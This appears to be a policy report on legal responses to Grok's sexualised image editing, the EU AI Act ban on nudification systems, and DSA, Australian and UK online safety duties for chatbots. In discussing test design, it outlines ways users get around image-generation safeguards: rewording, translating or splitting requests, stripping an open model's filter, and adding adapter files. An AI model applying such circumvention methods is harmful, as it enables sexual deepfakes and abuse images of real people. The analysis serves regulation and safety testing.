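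The British regulator Ofcom is investigating X as a social network. Under the duties listed in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X must properly assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and take such content down swiftly once it knows about it. Ofcom is also examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). These duties require a documented risk assessment and reasonable efforts to prevent and remove illegal content, but they don't prescribe a filter or a test.

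Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information in the week after it opened the case. According to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which the regulator updates as it plans new research, its staff then used Ofcom-managed accounts to examine X and Grok on X in February and March 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, calls this a behavioural audit. The audit gave Ofcom evidence that didn't depend on what X told it, but the notice's October 2026 update reports no results on image generation.

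That update does describe a different fault, which in certain circumstances still let accounts that hadn't completed an age check see pornography on X. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it, and the fix is the clearest improvement Ofcom has announced in the case. But Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation. After the fix, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making any findings on it, so that it could concentrate on illegal content.

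X made public commitments to Ofcom in May, but they concerned illegal hate and terrorist content. Ofcom planned another update on the Grok case before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

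The standalone Grok service is mostly outside Ofcom's powers. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that images a chatbot makes for one user, without searching the internet, are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic or the user can share them with other users of the service. For pornographic images, the duty is only to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the standalone service's creation of illegal images, although the editing reportedly continued there after X's fix.

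Data protection law doesn't have this gap, because a photo of an identifiable person is personal data wherever somebody uploads it. The ICO is investigating X and xAI over the development and deployment of Grok, including whether they had appropriate safeguards against harmful manipulated images. It can therefore examine the model more directly than Ofcom can.

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January. It had already asked X about Grok in September 2025 and had fined the company €120 million on other grounds, IT-Online reported. The legal basis is the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, which *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) places in Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) adds that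 X should have sent the Commission a separate risk report on Grok's functions before deploying them, if they had a critical impact on the platform's risks.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". To protect minors, the reports relied mainly on checking users' ages, which does not protect a child whose photo someone else uploads.

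Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a related system. She studied the legal and technical links between the two, and rejects the argument X could make that Grok is a separate service and doesn't belong in a report about X. Her case is strongest for the account that posted edited photos directly on X, and may be harder to apply to the standalone app. A decision from the Commission would help other platforms that are adding chatbots, but on 3 December, more than ten months after the case opened, Vergnolle was still waiting for one.

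The US states of Virginia and Oregon have sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI, among others. The lawsuits came ten months after the international uproar (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards, including in January, when X announced limits on editing images of real people. The state can make this claim without a law on AI, but it has to show that what the companies told consumers was false or misleading. Journalists' retests could be useful evidence.

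Virginia also relies on Grok's published system prompts. In these, xAI told the model to "assume good intent", imposed few restrictions on sexual content and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that a person is underage. Publishing the prompts has given the state evidence it might not otherwise have had. But if the state took the text from xAI's GitHub archive, it may have to prove that the same lines were in use when the editing feature launched.

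Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. At that rate, 100,000 violations would bring the total to $250 million, but the state has not yet proved how many occurred. According to Clubic, SpaceX told investors before its stock market flotation that the legal risks connected with Grok exceeded the equivalent of €460 million.

The most direct demand for a safeguard comes from an individual, the Labour MP Jess Asato. She wants the High Court to make xAI build permanent protections into Grok so that it stops producing sexualised images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). An order could protect her more quickly than a regulator's general findings. But the court would have to decide what "permanent" means for a model that xAI keeps changing, and probably how to check compliance.

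### Users' responsibility and freedom of expression

X and its sister company blame the people who request illegal images. X threatened to suspend their accounts permanently and report them to the police. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first case against a user (Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). By late November the company had brought at least three such cases in federal courts. SpaceXSI calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and wants people who try to make it prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law".

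Users are responsible for what they ask for. British law has made this explicit since 6 February 2026, when it became an offence to create an intimate image of somebody without consent, or to request one. But the regulators' cases concern whether the companies did enough to prevent and remove the images, which a user's guilt doesn't settle. Grok made about 190 sexualised images a minute over the 11 days that CCDH studied. Even if only a small share were illegal, courts could never deal with them one user at a time, whereas a working filter could have stopped most of them before they were made.

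Virginia goes further and alleges that the companies wanted weak safeguards. It claims they removed standard protections and advertised a "spicy mode" to attract users to a product that was behind its competitors. In France, prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites. Regulators don't need to prove these alleged motives to show that a risk assessment was missing or inadequate.

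Musk complained that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. The objection has some force against blocking a whole service, which also cuts off millions of lawful conversations. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site in the most serious cases, but it acknowledges that the law sets a high bar and that such an order could affect freedom of expression. The objection is much weaker against a filter that stops Grok from undressing strangers. Such a filter would sometimes refuse a harmless holiday picture, a real but modest drawback that testers can measure.

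### What a pre-release test would have had to contain

British and EU law already required X to assess risks in writing, and both authorities are asking whether it did so before major changes. Neither law specifies which requests a tester should try. The EU Code of Practice might not have helped either, since sexual deepfakes are not among its four compulsory risks.

A useful test would have started with photos of consenting adults and simple requests, such as replacing someone's clothes with a bikini. Testers needed no jailbreak to expose this failure. Even if Grok had complied with only half of such requests, the chance of it refusing ten in a row would have been 1 in 1,024, so one person could probably have found the problem within minutes. Testers should then have tried euphemisms, a series of small edits, and requests stating that the person had not consented.

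Tests involving children need a different method, because it is a crime in Britain to possess sexualised images of them, even artificial ones. The company could have switched off image generation and recorded only whether its filters would have blocked each request. It could also have used ordinary photos of clothed teenagers to check how often its software mistook them for adults. Anyone reviewing the system prompt should have questioned the lines about good intent and the word "teenage" at the same time.

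The testers would have had to repeat all this on X, in the app and on the website, with both free and paid accounts, making six combinations, or more if the safeguards vary by country. Testing only on X would have missed the gap that remained after 14 January.

The test report also needed a limit on failures, based on how many people would use the feature. Grok made about 420,000 images a day in the period CCDH studied. If one request in ten asked Grok to undress somebody and the safeguards missed 1% of those requests, Grok would still produce about 420 abusive images a day. By the same arithmetic as for the AI Office's random samples, testers would need 299 representative attempts with no failures to be confident that the safeguards missed even as few as 1%. Somebody with the authority to delay the launch should have decided in advance what would happen if testers found a failure.

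No such test covers everything users will think of, so the plan should also have included checks on Grok's images from the first day. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, Vergnolle writes, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. But even a team that small could have looked at 600 random images in a day. At the rate CCDH found, that sample would have had a 95% chance of including at least one sexualised image of a child. If the first day was typical, xAI could have known Grok was producing such images by 30 December, ten days before X limited the feature to paying users.

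## The EU ban on systems that lack safeguards against sexual deepfakes and child abuse images

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make child abuse images or sexual deepfakes of real people, if the provider built them for that purpose or failed to give them adequate safeguards. The ban applies to the image generator itself, whereas in the Grok cases European regulators have had to rely on general duties to assess risks and protect personal data.

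### What Article 5 now prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act bans practices that the EU considers unacceptable, such as social scoring. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more. Point (ba) covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. This ban does not apply if the person gave "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

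A provider may not put a system on the EU market in either of these situations:

- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- The system's design, training, abilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These must reliably prevent the material and correct any misuse that the provider observes or others report.

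A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making sexual deepfakes or child abuse images, so generating a nude image by accident doesn't breach it. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons, so *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) is too broad in saying that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make such material. A teenager who uses AI to turn a classmate's photo into a nude image may have committed a crime under national law, but the AI Act doesn't apply to them.

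The ban is also narrower than the Grok scandal might suggest. Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, limits intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. It excludes partly nude pictures that show neither these parts nor sexual activity. Many of Grok's pictures put women in bikinis, and a system that made only such pictures would probably be legal under point (ba), though the company might still break other laws. The ban also excludes cartoonish bodies, but not realistic bodies in absurd settings, because the test is whether the person looks or sounds real.

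### A late addition to the law

The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version to their negotiating positions in March 2026. The final text describes the ban's conditions in more detail than either version. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, credits members of Parliament with starting the initiative. Small nudification apps had caused scandals for years, but Köver thinks Grok attracted the most public attention.

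The member states' representatives confirmed the compromise on 13 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026). Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, and the EU published it on 24 July. Providers then had a little over four months to adapt their systems. The Commission published draft guidelines on how to apply the ban only on the day the ban took effect, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

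### How recital 12 defines adequate safeguards

Article 5 doesn't name any safeguards, so providers have to look to recital 12 for examples. Recitals help authorities and courts interpret the articles but aren't binding on their own, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online edition.

The recital gives examples of safeguards for both the development and operation of a system. During development, a provider can clean the training data and train the model to refuse. Once the system is running, the provider can check prompts, filter outputs, restrict what users may do, look for signs of abuse and act on reports of it. Safeguards "could include" these measures, so a provider may be able to comply without some of them, and having all of them doesn't prove that they work.

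Safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. To be adequate, they must also both match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material. A company that installs the same filter as its leading competitors may match the state of the art, but it still fails if the filter works badly on its own product. A company with good test results could also fall short if it ignored a protection that had become standard elsewhere.

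The word "demonstrably" probably matters most in practice, because it means that a provider needs evidence beyond a description of the filter. The recital doesn't specify what kind of test is needed or set a pass mark, so it is unclear whether blocking 99.9% of requests to undress somebody would be a sufficient reduction. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds stricter than the recital. If the two conflict, the article prevails.

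Providers must also plan for people who try to get around the safeguards. Recital 12 includes circumvention that is reasonably foreseeable and works "without significant technical modification". Article 5 contains a similar phrase, so this part is binding. Rewording a request, translating it or splitting it into several small edits requires no technical modification, so testing only direct requests is not enough.

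The article also requires providers to correct misuse. Testing at launch can't satisfy this duty, because the provider needs a way to receive reports and fix the problems they reveal. Neither the article nor Recital 12 sets a deadline for the fix. The recital only requires corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, taking into account how the provider distributes it.

### A nudification app

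The ban applies most clearly to a website that advertises its ability to undress anyone in a photo. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on how the provider promotes it, so the advertisement is evidence of that purpose. If the purpose is to make nude images of people without their consent, filters would not exempt the site from the ban.

The law requires consent from the person in the picture. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that the most popular nudifier sites rely mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings in which the user confirms having consent. These record only the user's claim, so they are weak support for an operator's defence that it intends the tool only for images of people who have agreed. Recital 12 expects systems intended for intimate images to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's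 consent.

The text doesn't specify how to do this. A lawful adult business might ask the person in the photo to take a live selfie and confirm each use, but it would then collect more sensitive data, and the recital also requires the provider to follow data protection law.

### An image editor with a weak filter

A general image editor might refuse to undress a stranger when asked directly but comply when the user rewords the request as an art project. The provider didn't intend this, so the case depends on whether the result is foreseeable and reproducible and whether the safeguards are adequate.

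After the Grok affair, any provider should foresee that users will try to make prohibited images. It is harder to say whether the result is reproducible. Suppose an image editor's filter misses 5% of reworded requests. A user who tries 20 different wordings has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the attempts are independent. Regulators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same editor, depending on whether they repeat one prompt or keep changing it. Providers should also combine the filter with other safeguards. For example, suspending accounts after three attempts would reduce the chance of success to about 14%.

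If a common rewording reliably defeats the filter, the safeguards are very likely inadequate. A new and elaborate jailbreak is harder to judge. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block prompts for nude or sexual pictures of a person, but that users can get around these blocks too. If every leading filter shares a weakness, a provider could match the state of the art and still be unable to show that its safeguards work. The recital requires both, so strictly the provider would fail. But the recital only requires measures that are reasonable for the system, and an authority could decide that nobody could reasonably have done better.

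Once somebody reports the jailbreak, a provider that runs the editor on its own servers has little excuse for leaving the gap open, because it can update the filter for every user at once.

### A model that anyone can download

The ban is most difficult to apply to open models. The Act exempts open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 5. But Article 5 bans AI *systems*, and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system. A company that publishes only model weights could therefore argue that it hasn't released a system. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases as one way of distributing a system, which suggests that lawmakers wanted to include at least some of them, but it doesn't explain when a model on its own becomes a system.

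Suppose the release does count as a system. If it makes sexual deepfakes in response to ordinary prompts, the provider needed safeguards. Data cleaning and refusal training are the obvious ones, because they remain in every downloaded copy. If the model refuses at first, much depends on what users must do to change that. The text doesn't define "significant technical modification", and these four cases show the difficulty:

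| What the user does | Is it a significant technical modification? |
|---|---|
| Rewords the prompt | No |
| Deletes the line of code that calls a separate filter | Unclear: it takes seconds but changes the software |
| Adds a ready-made file that teaches the model to draw nudes | Unclear: it takes little skill but greatly changes what the model can do |
| Retrains the model on thousands of new images | Probably yes |

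If "significant" refers to the size of the technical change, adding a ready-made file could release the original provider from responsibility. If it refers to the effort and skill a user needs, the provider may have to expect such files. The second reading fits the purpose of the ban better, since safeguards that an unskilled user can get around in minutes don't protect victims. But it would make the provider responsible for files that other people publish later.

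Correcting misuse is also harder, because the provider can release a safer version and stop offering the old one but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The recital ties corrective measures to the way a provider distributes its system, which seems to allow for this limit.

### Objections about open models and jailbreaks

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation, supported the ban but wanted to limit who would be liable. The April policy brief *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) argues that nobody can guarantee that a safeguard will never fail. It opposes banning systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort. If a third party removes an open model's protections, the brief would hold that party liable instead of the original developer. Otherwise, according to Köver's account of this position, the law could hold back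 free research and leave the market to the large companies that already dominate it.

The final text largely addresses them. It allows general-purpose generators that have adequate safeguards, and it doesn't hold the original provider responsible for results that require significant technical modification. Köver writes that somebody who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards creates a new system and is liable for it. This isn't explicit in Article 5, but it follows if that person offers the altered version to others, which makes them its provider. If they keep it for private use, probably only criminal law applies to them.

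Other researchers think the law should go further. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known to host sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found 50 members depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. For most of the 50, the evidence was indirect, such as a search result or a page built around their name, but eight were visibly shown in manipulated sexual images. The researchers want the ban to cover the misuse of open models and also "gateway" sites, which place links to a nudification tool next to a politician's biography or portrait. A gateway site may not itself provide an AI system, so it could easily fall outside Article 5 as written.

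The dispute over open models is partly about evidence. Mantzarlis found that at least two nudification sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This shows that such sites build on open models, but not whether stronger safeguards in the original release would have stopped them, since an operator with technical staff might have removed those too. AlgorithmWatch is right that the operator should be liable first, since it chose to offer the service, but that does not excuse a developer whose model makes the same images without any changes.

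### Who enforces the ban

National authorities and the EU's AI Office share supervision. The AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. It also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore supervises Grok on X and Google's Gemini app, while a national authority supervises a nudification site built on someone else's model.

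NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) predicts that Ireland's AI office, then five months old, will be at the forefront of enforcement because Google and Meta have their European headquarters there. That overstates the office's role for those companies' own generators, since enforcement there falls mostly to EU authorities in Brussels. Germany's authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Köver reports that it received more than 40 new posts for its AI Act duties. Austria hadn't named an authority by the day the ban took effect, according to Grüne (2026), a press release from the Austrian Greens.

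The AI Office has powers over these systems similar to those it has over models, and it can also inspect a company's premises and copy its records. A national authority that suspects a system under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is a long time for someone whose photo is already circulating. Individuals can also complain directly or go to court.

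For generators inside large platforms, Recital 32 makes the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point. It allows officials to use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees. The Commission has been investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act since January, but it may not be able to use what X told it in a case about the new ban and might have to ask again.

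Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of the two, as it is for fines on model providers. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000. An order to take the system off the market is probably a greater threat to a small operator, if the authority can find out who runs it.

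### The first days

On the morning of 2 December, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites in Germany and Italy. NewsIreland.EU reported that the tenth, which seemed to have closed, was governed by Estonian law. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

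It is too soon to judge enforcement after one day, particularly against operators who may be outside the EU. Still, the operators had known about the deadline since July, and the Greens say the Commission promised to enforce the ban from the first day.

The Commission first acted against distribution. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act. The companies must explain how they assess the risk that their services spread nudification apps, and what they do to stop users from downloading illegal ones. This makes sense because an app store can remove an app even when its developer ignores EU regulators. Mantzarlis also found that nudification websites depend on large companies such as Cloudflare and Google. Shultz and colleagues want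 legal duties to cover hosts, payment providers and domain registrars too.

Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The method avoided harming anybody but limits what the test can prove, because the ban protects identifiable people and making these nudes was legal. The sites could claim that they would have stopped a photo of a real person, although nothing in the results suggests they could tell the difference.

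To close this gap, Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full insight into how the sites process photos, or creating a legal safe harbour for tests with real photos donated by volunteers. A volunteer could consent to the test while the tester gives the site no proof of that consent. If the site makes the nude anyway, that would show it has no reliable way of checking consent.

### When a test for child abuse images is a crime

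Volunteers can't solve the problem for child abuse images, because nobody can consent to a sexual image of a child. A tester who gets a model to generate one may have committed a crime by making and possessing it. Yet under recital 12, providers are expected to demonstrate that their safeguards prevent this material.

The EU regulation makes an exception to point (bb) where national law provides a "without right" defence, a term from the EU's 2011 directive against child sexual abuse. Recital 13 gives examples of such legitimate activity, including red-teaming and evaluation to check whether a system complies with the ban. But the exception depends on each member state's criminal law, and a recital can't create a defence that national law lacks, so the same test could be legally safe in one country and risky in another. The recital also mentions only tests of compliance with this ban, so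 it is less certain that the exception would cover a university team comparing ten models for a broader study.

Britain chose a more direct solution in November 2025, when the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether a model produces abuse images, without being prosecuted for the result. The government also wanted experts to design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect testers' wellbeing.

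The announcement gave nobody legal protection. Testers are protected only once the provision is in force and a designation covers them, and a company that starts before then risks prosecution under the ordinary offences. But if the scheme works as described, it has a clear advantage over the EU's approach, because an authorised tester knows before the test that it is legal, while someone relying on a defence may have to persuade a prosecutor or a court afterwards.

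In 2025, US federal law had no general exception for red-teaming. People charged with possessing child abuse images had a defence if they had fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement. This might protect a moderator who comes across one image by accident, but it is poorly suited to systematic testing. If a safeguard misses 1% of requests, the 299 attempts needed to check for failures at that rate would produce about three illegal images on average, which is too many for the defence to apply.

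Without legal protection, providers can still test parts of the system. They can check whether the filters would block a request before any image is made, and test separately whether the model can draw nude adults and whether it can draw clothed children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them. A provider that removes all nudity from the training data and confirms that the model can't draw nude adults has some indirect evidence of safety, without making an illegal image. This approach would not help a provider that wants its model to make lawful adult content.

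## Online safety law applied to chatbots in the EU, Australia and the UK

The EU's ban on nudification systems targets particular outputs. Online safety law is broader, because it requires a company to manage the risks its service creates for users. Legislators wrote most of these laws with social networks and search engines in mind, so regulators in the EU, Australia and the UK have had to work out which chatbots the laws cover.

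### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It is the first chatbot to face the law's strictest duties, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). A service qualifies if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT, more than Microsoft's Bing (119 million) but fewer than Google Search (364 million). These are the companies' own figures, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the method used to calculate them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

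The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) treats ChatGPT as a search engine, although it often answers without searching. The Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web in response to a prompt. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. Similar chatbots can therefore come under the DSA either as services of their own or as features of a platform.

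It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million are users of the search function, only part of ChatGPT's audience. The decision doesn't appear to separate the functions. However, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, so it could also exclude ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for calling chat a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess along with search.

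The DSA clearly applies when a teenager asks ChatGPT for fasting advice and it looks up several websites. If the same teenager discusses her weight with it every night for a month and it never searches, OpenAI could argue that these conversations are outside the designation. Accepting this argument would exclude many of the conversations in which users are most likely to become dependent on a chatbot. The Commission should settle the point early, because OpenAI's first risk assessment will depend on it.

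Size is also a crude measure of risk, because a companion app with two million lonely users falls far below the threshold no matter how much it harms them.

### The yearly cycle, step by step

The new duties begin four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. The Commission gives the deadline as January 2027, and PPC Land gives it as the end of December. OpenAI must then repeat the same cycle every year.

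It starts with a risk assessment. Under Article 34 of the DSA, OpenAI must examine how the design, operation and use of its service could contribute to four groups of harm:

- the spread of illegal content
- damage to fundamental rights, including children's rights and media pluralism
- damage to public debate, elections or public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being

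OpenAI must also assess a new function before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. A memory feature that lets ChatGPT bring up private things a user told it in the past might well qualify. Advertising, which OpenAI introduced in Europe in August, might also qualify, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say the company must now include it in its assessment. OpenAI must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

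OpenAI must then reduce the risks it has found. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures and gives examples, including changing the service's design, testing and adapting its algorithms, and protecting children. If the assessment finds that long conversations weaken ChatGPT's responses to suicidal users, OpenAI could retrain the model, add a separate classifier or interrupt such conversations with an offer of help. The DSA leaves the choice of measures to the company and sets no maximum failure rate.

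An outside firm, which OpenAI selects and pays, then carries out an audit. The firm must not have sold OpenAI other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the result. OpenAI must give it access to the relevant data and premises. The auditors check compliance with each duty and give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The Commission's detailed rules on audits allow them to test algorithms themselves, so they could run a few hundred conversations about suicide through ChatGPT instead of only reading OpenAI's results.

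If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditors make recommendations and OpenAI has one month to explain how it will carry them out. If it rejects one, it must justify this and describe what it has done instead to fix the problem, which gives the Commission a written record it can use later.

OpenAI sends the Commission and the Irish regulator the risk assessment, the list of measures, the audit report and its reply to the audit. It must publish them within three months of receiving the audit report, but can remove confidential information and details that would create security risks.

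| Approximate date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | First risk assessment and measures against the risks |
| By January 2028 | First audit report |
| By February 2028 | Reply to the auditors' recommendations |
| By April 2028 | Publication |

On this timetable, the public may wait about 19 months after the designation to read the first assessment. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models the assessment describes.

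Researchers can look for problems in the meantime. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks and the measures against them, while other researchers have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. The right to public data is much less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, because almost all chatbot conversations are private. Requesting internal data can be slow. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications from researchers by the end of 2025, and that the applicants withdrew six of them.

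### How this differs from testing a model

The AI Act's rules for advanced models start from what a model can do, such as how much it would help someone build a chemical weapon. The DSA addresses a service's effects on the public, including harms that a model can cause without any dangerous ability. It explicitly names physical and mental well-being, unlike the four compulsory risks in the Code of Practice. Lena-Maria Boswald of the German think tank Interface told The Straits Times that the DSA could widen the scope of OpenAI's existing duties under the AI Act.

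The two laws also cover different products. If a bank runs its help desk on an OpenAI model, the AI Act's duties still apply to the model, but the designation doesn't cover the help desk because it isn't ChatGPT. If OpenAI added advertisements to ChatGPT, it would still have to reassess the service, even if the model stayed the same.

Scale also matters more under the DSA. If a safeguard fails for one user in 100,000 each month, a test with 1,000 prompts would probably miss it, but among 159.1 million users the failure would affect about 1,600 people a month. OpenAI can find such failures in complaints and samples of real conversations, which a test before release can't supply.

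A company can follow every step of the cycle and still examine the wrong things. Designated services have had generative features for years, but Vergnolle found that X's annual risk reports never assessed Grok. In March 2024 the Commission asked Bing and seven other services how they limited the risks of generative AI. Two months later it sent Microsoft a legally binding demand for internal documents and data that were missing from Bing's first reply. The Commission did this without waiting for an audit, which might have uncovered the same material.

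The shopping platform Temu is a better guide to what happens when a risk assessment is poor. The Commission fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products, almost exactly two years after designating it. In its preliminary findings, the Commission had criticised Temu for relying on general industry information instead of details about its own marketplace. It also used evidence from mystery shoppers, who found unsafe baby toys and electronics. Officials could test ChatGPT in a similar way by posing as users in distress and comparing its replies with OpenAI's account.

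Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to EU Reporter's *Digital Services Act*. That is twice the maximum for a model provider under the AI Act. But the DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case. If a case against OpenAI took as long as Temu's, a fine would come in the late summer of 2028.

### Australia: a duty to test

Australia goes further than the EU in one respect, because its online safety rules expressly require some AI services to test their models. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, set these rules in a legally binding industry standard for "designated internet services", a broad category of websites and apps. The standard took effect in December 2024.

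The standard creates a category called high-impact generative AI services, which let users produce material with machine learning and can generate "high-impact" content. That term comes from Australia's classification system for films, games and publications, and includes child abuse material and content that promotes terrorism. A nudification app plainly belongs in the category. A service is outside it if its controls make the risk of such content immaterial, so a general chatbot's status depends on how well its safeguards work.

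This is a sensible way to concentrate on the riskiest services, regardless of how many users they have. But a provider that considers its safeguards excellent can decide that it isn't in the category and so has no duty to test them under these provisions. It would need good test results to justify that decision, and a provider with poor tests is most likely to get it wrong.

Services within the category must regularly review and test their models for the risk of being used to make the worst material, then promptly adjust the models and add safeguards to reduce the risks they find. The standard has no equivalent of China's 1,000 questions and 90% pass mark, so providers decide what to ask and how often to test. The standard also applies to platforms that distribute models made by others, which the EU's ban on nudification systems may not cover.

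The maximum penalty for a company is A$49.5 million, and eSafety has already used the threat of it. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company whose nudification sites had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month, and in November it announced that the company had blocked access from Australia. The block protected Australians but did not make the software safer, and users elsewhere could still reach it. After talks with eSafety, Hugging Face changed its terms to require people who upload models to take steps to reduce misuse. This change applies worldwide, but its effect depends on whether Hugging Face enforces its terms.

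A second set of codes deals with material that is legal for adults but harmful to children. Industry associations drafted these codes and eSafety registered them, which makes them enforceable with the same maximum penalty. The codes that took effect on 9 March 2026 cover companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a personal or emotional relationship with their users. Services that could have sexual conversations with children, or expose them to content about self-harm, must prevent this, in many cases by checking users' ages. Age checks don't change what a chatbot tells an adult in a suicidal crisis, so the codes only supplement the duty to test.

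### What Australia's legal notices can reveal

eSafety can also require a company to answer detailed questions about safety. In October 2025 it sent such notices to the companies behind four companion chatbot services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It wanted to know how they protected children from sexual content and from encouragement of suicide and self-harm. A company that ignores a notice risks a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day.

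Google disclosed complaints about its Gemini model in response to an earlier round of eSafety notices on terrorist and extremist content. Reuters reported in March 2025 that, over nearly a year, users had submitted 258 reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist or extremist material and 86 of suspected child abuse material. Google also told eSafety that it matched images against a database of known files to catch child abuse material made with Gemini, but didn't do so for terrorist material.

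The second answer is more useful because it identifies a safeguard that Google used for one type of content but not another. The complaint figures are hard to interpret because they were worldwide totals of reports, which Google stressed were not confirmed violations. eSafety couldn't calculate a failure rate because it didn't have the number of images Gemini had made or the share of harmful requests it had refused. A company can therefore answer every question in a notice honestly without giving the regulator enough information to judge its safeguards.

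### Which chatbots British law covers

Eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, and both groups turn to them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). But whether the Online Safety Act protects a child using a chatbot depends on how that chatbot works.

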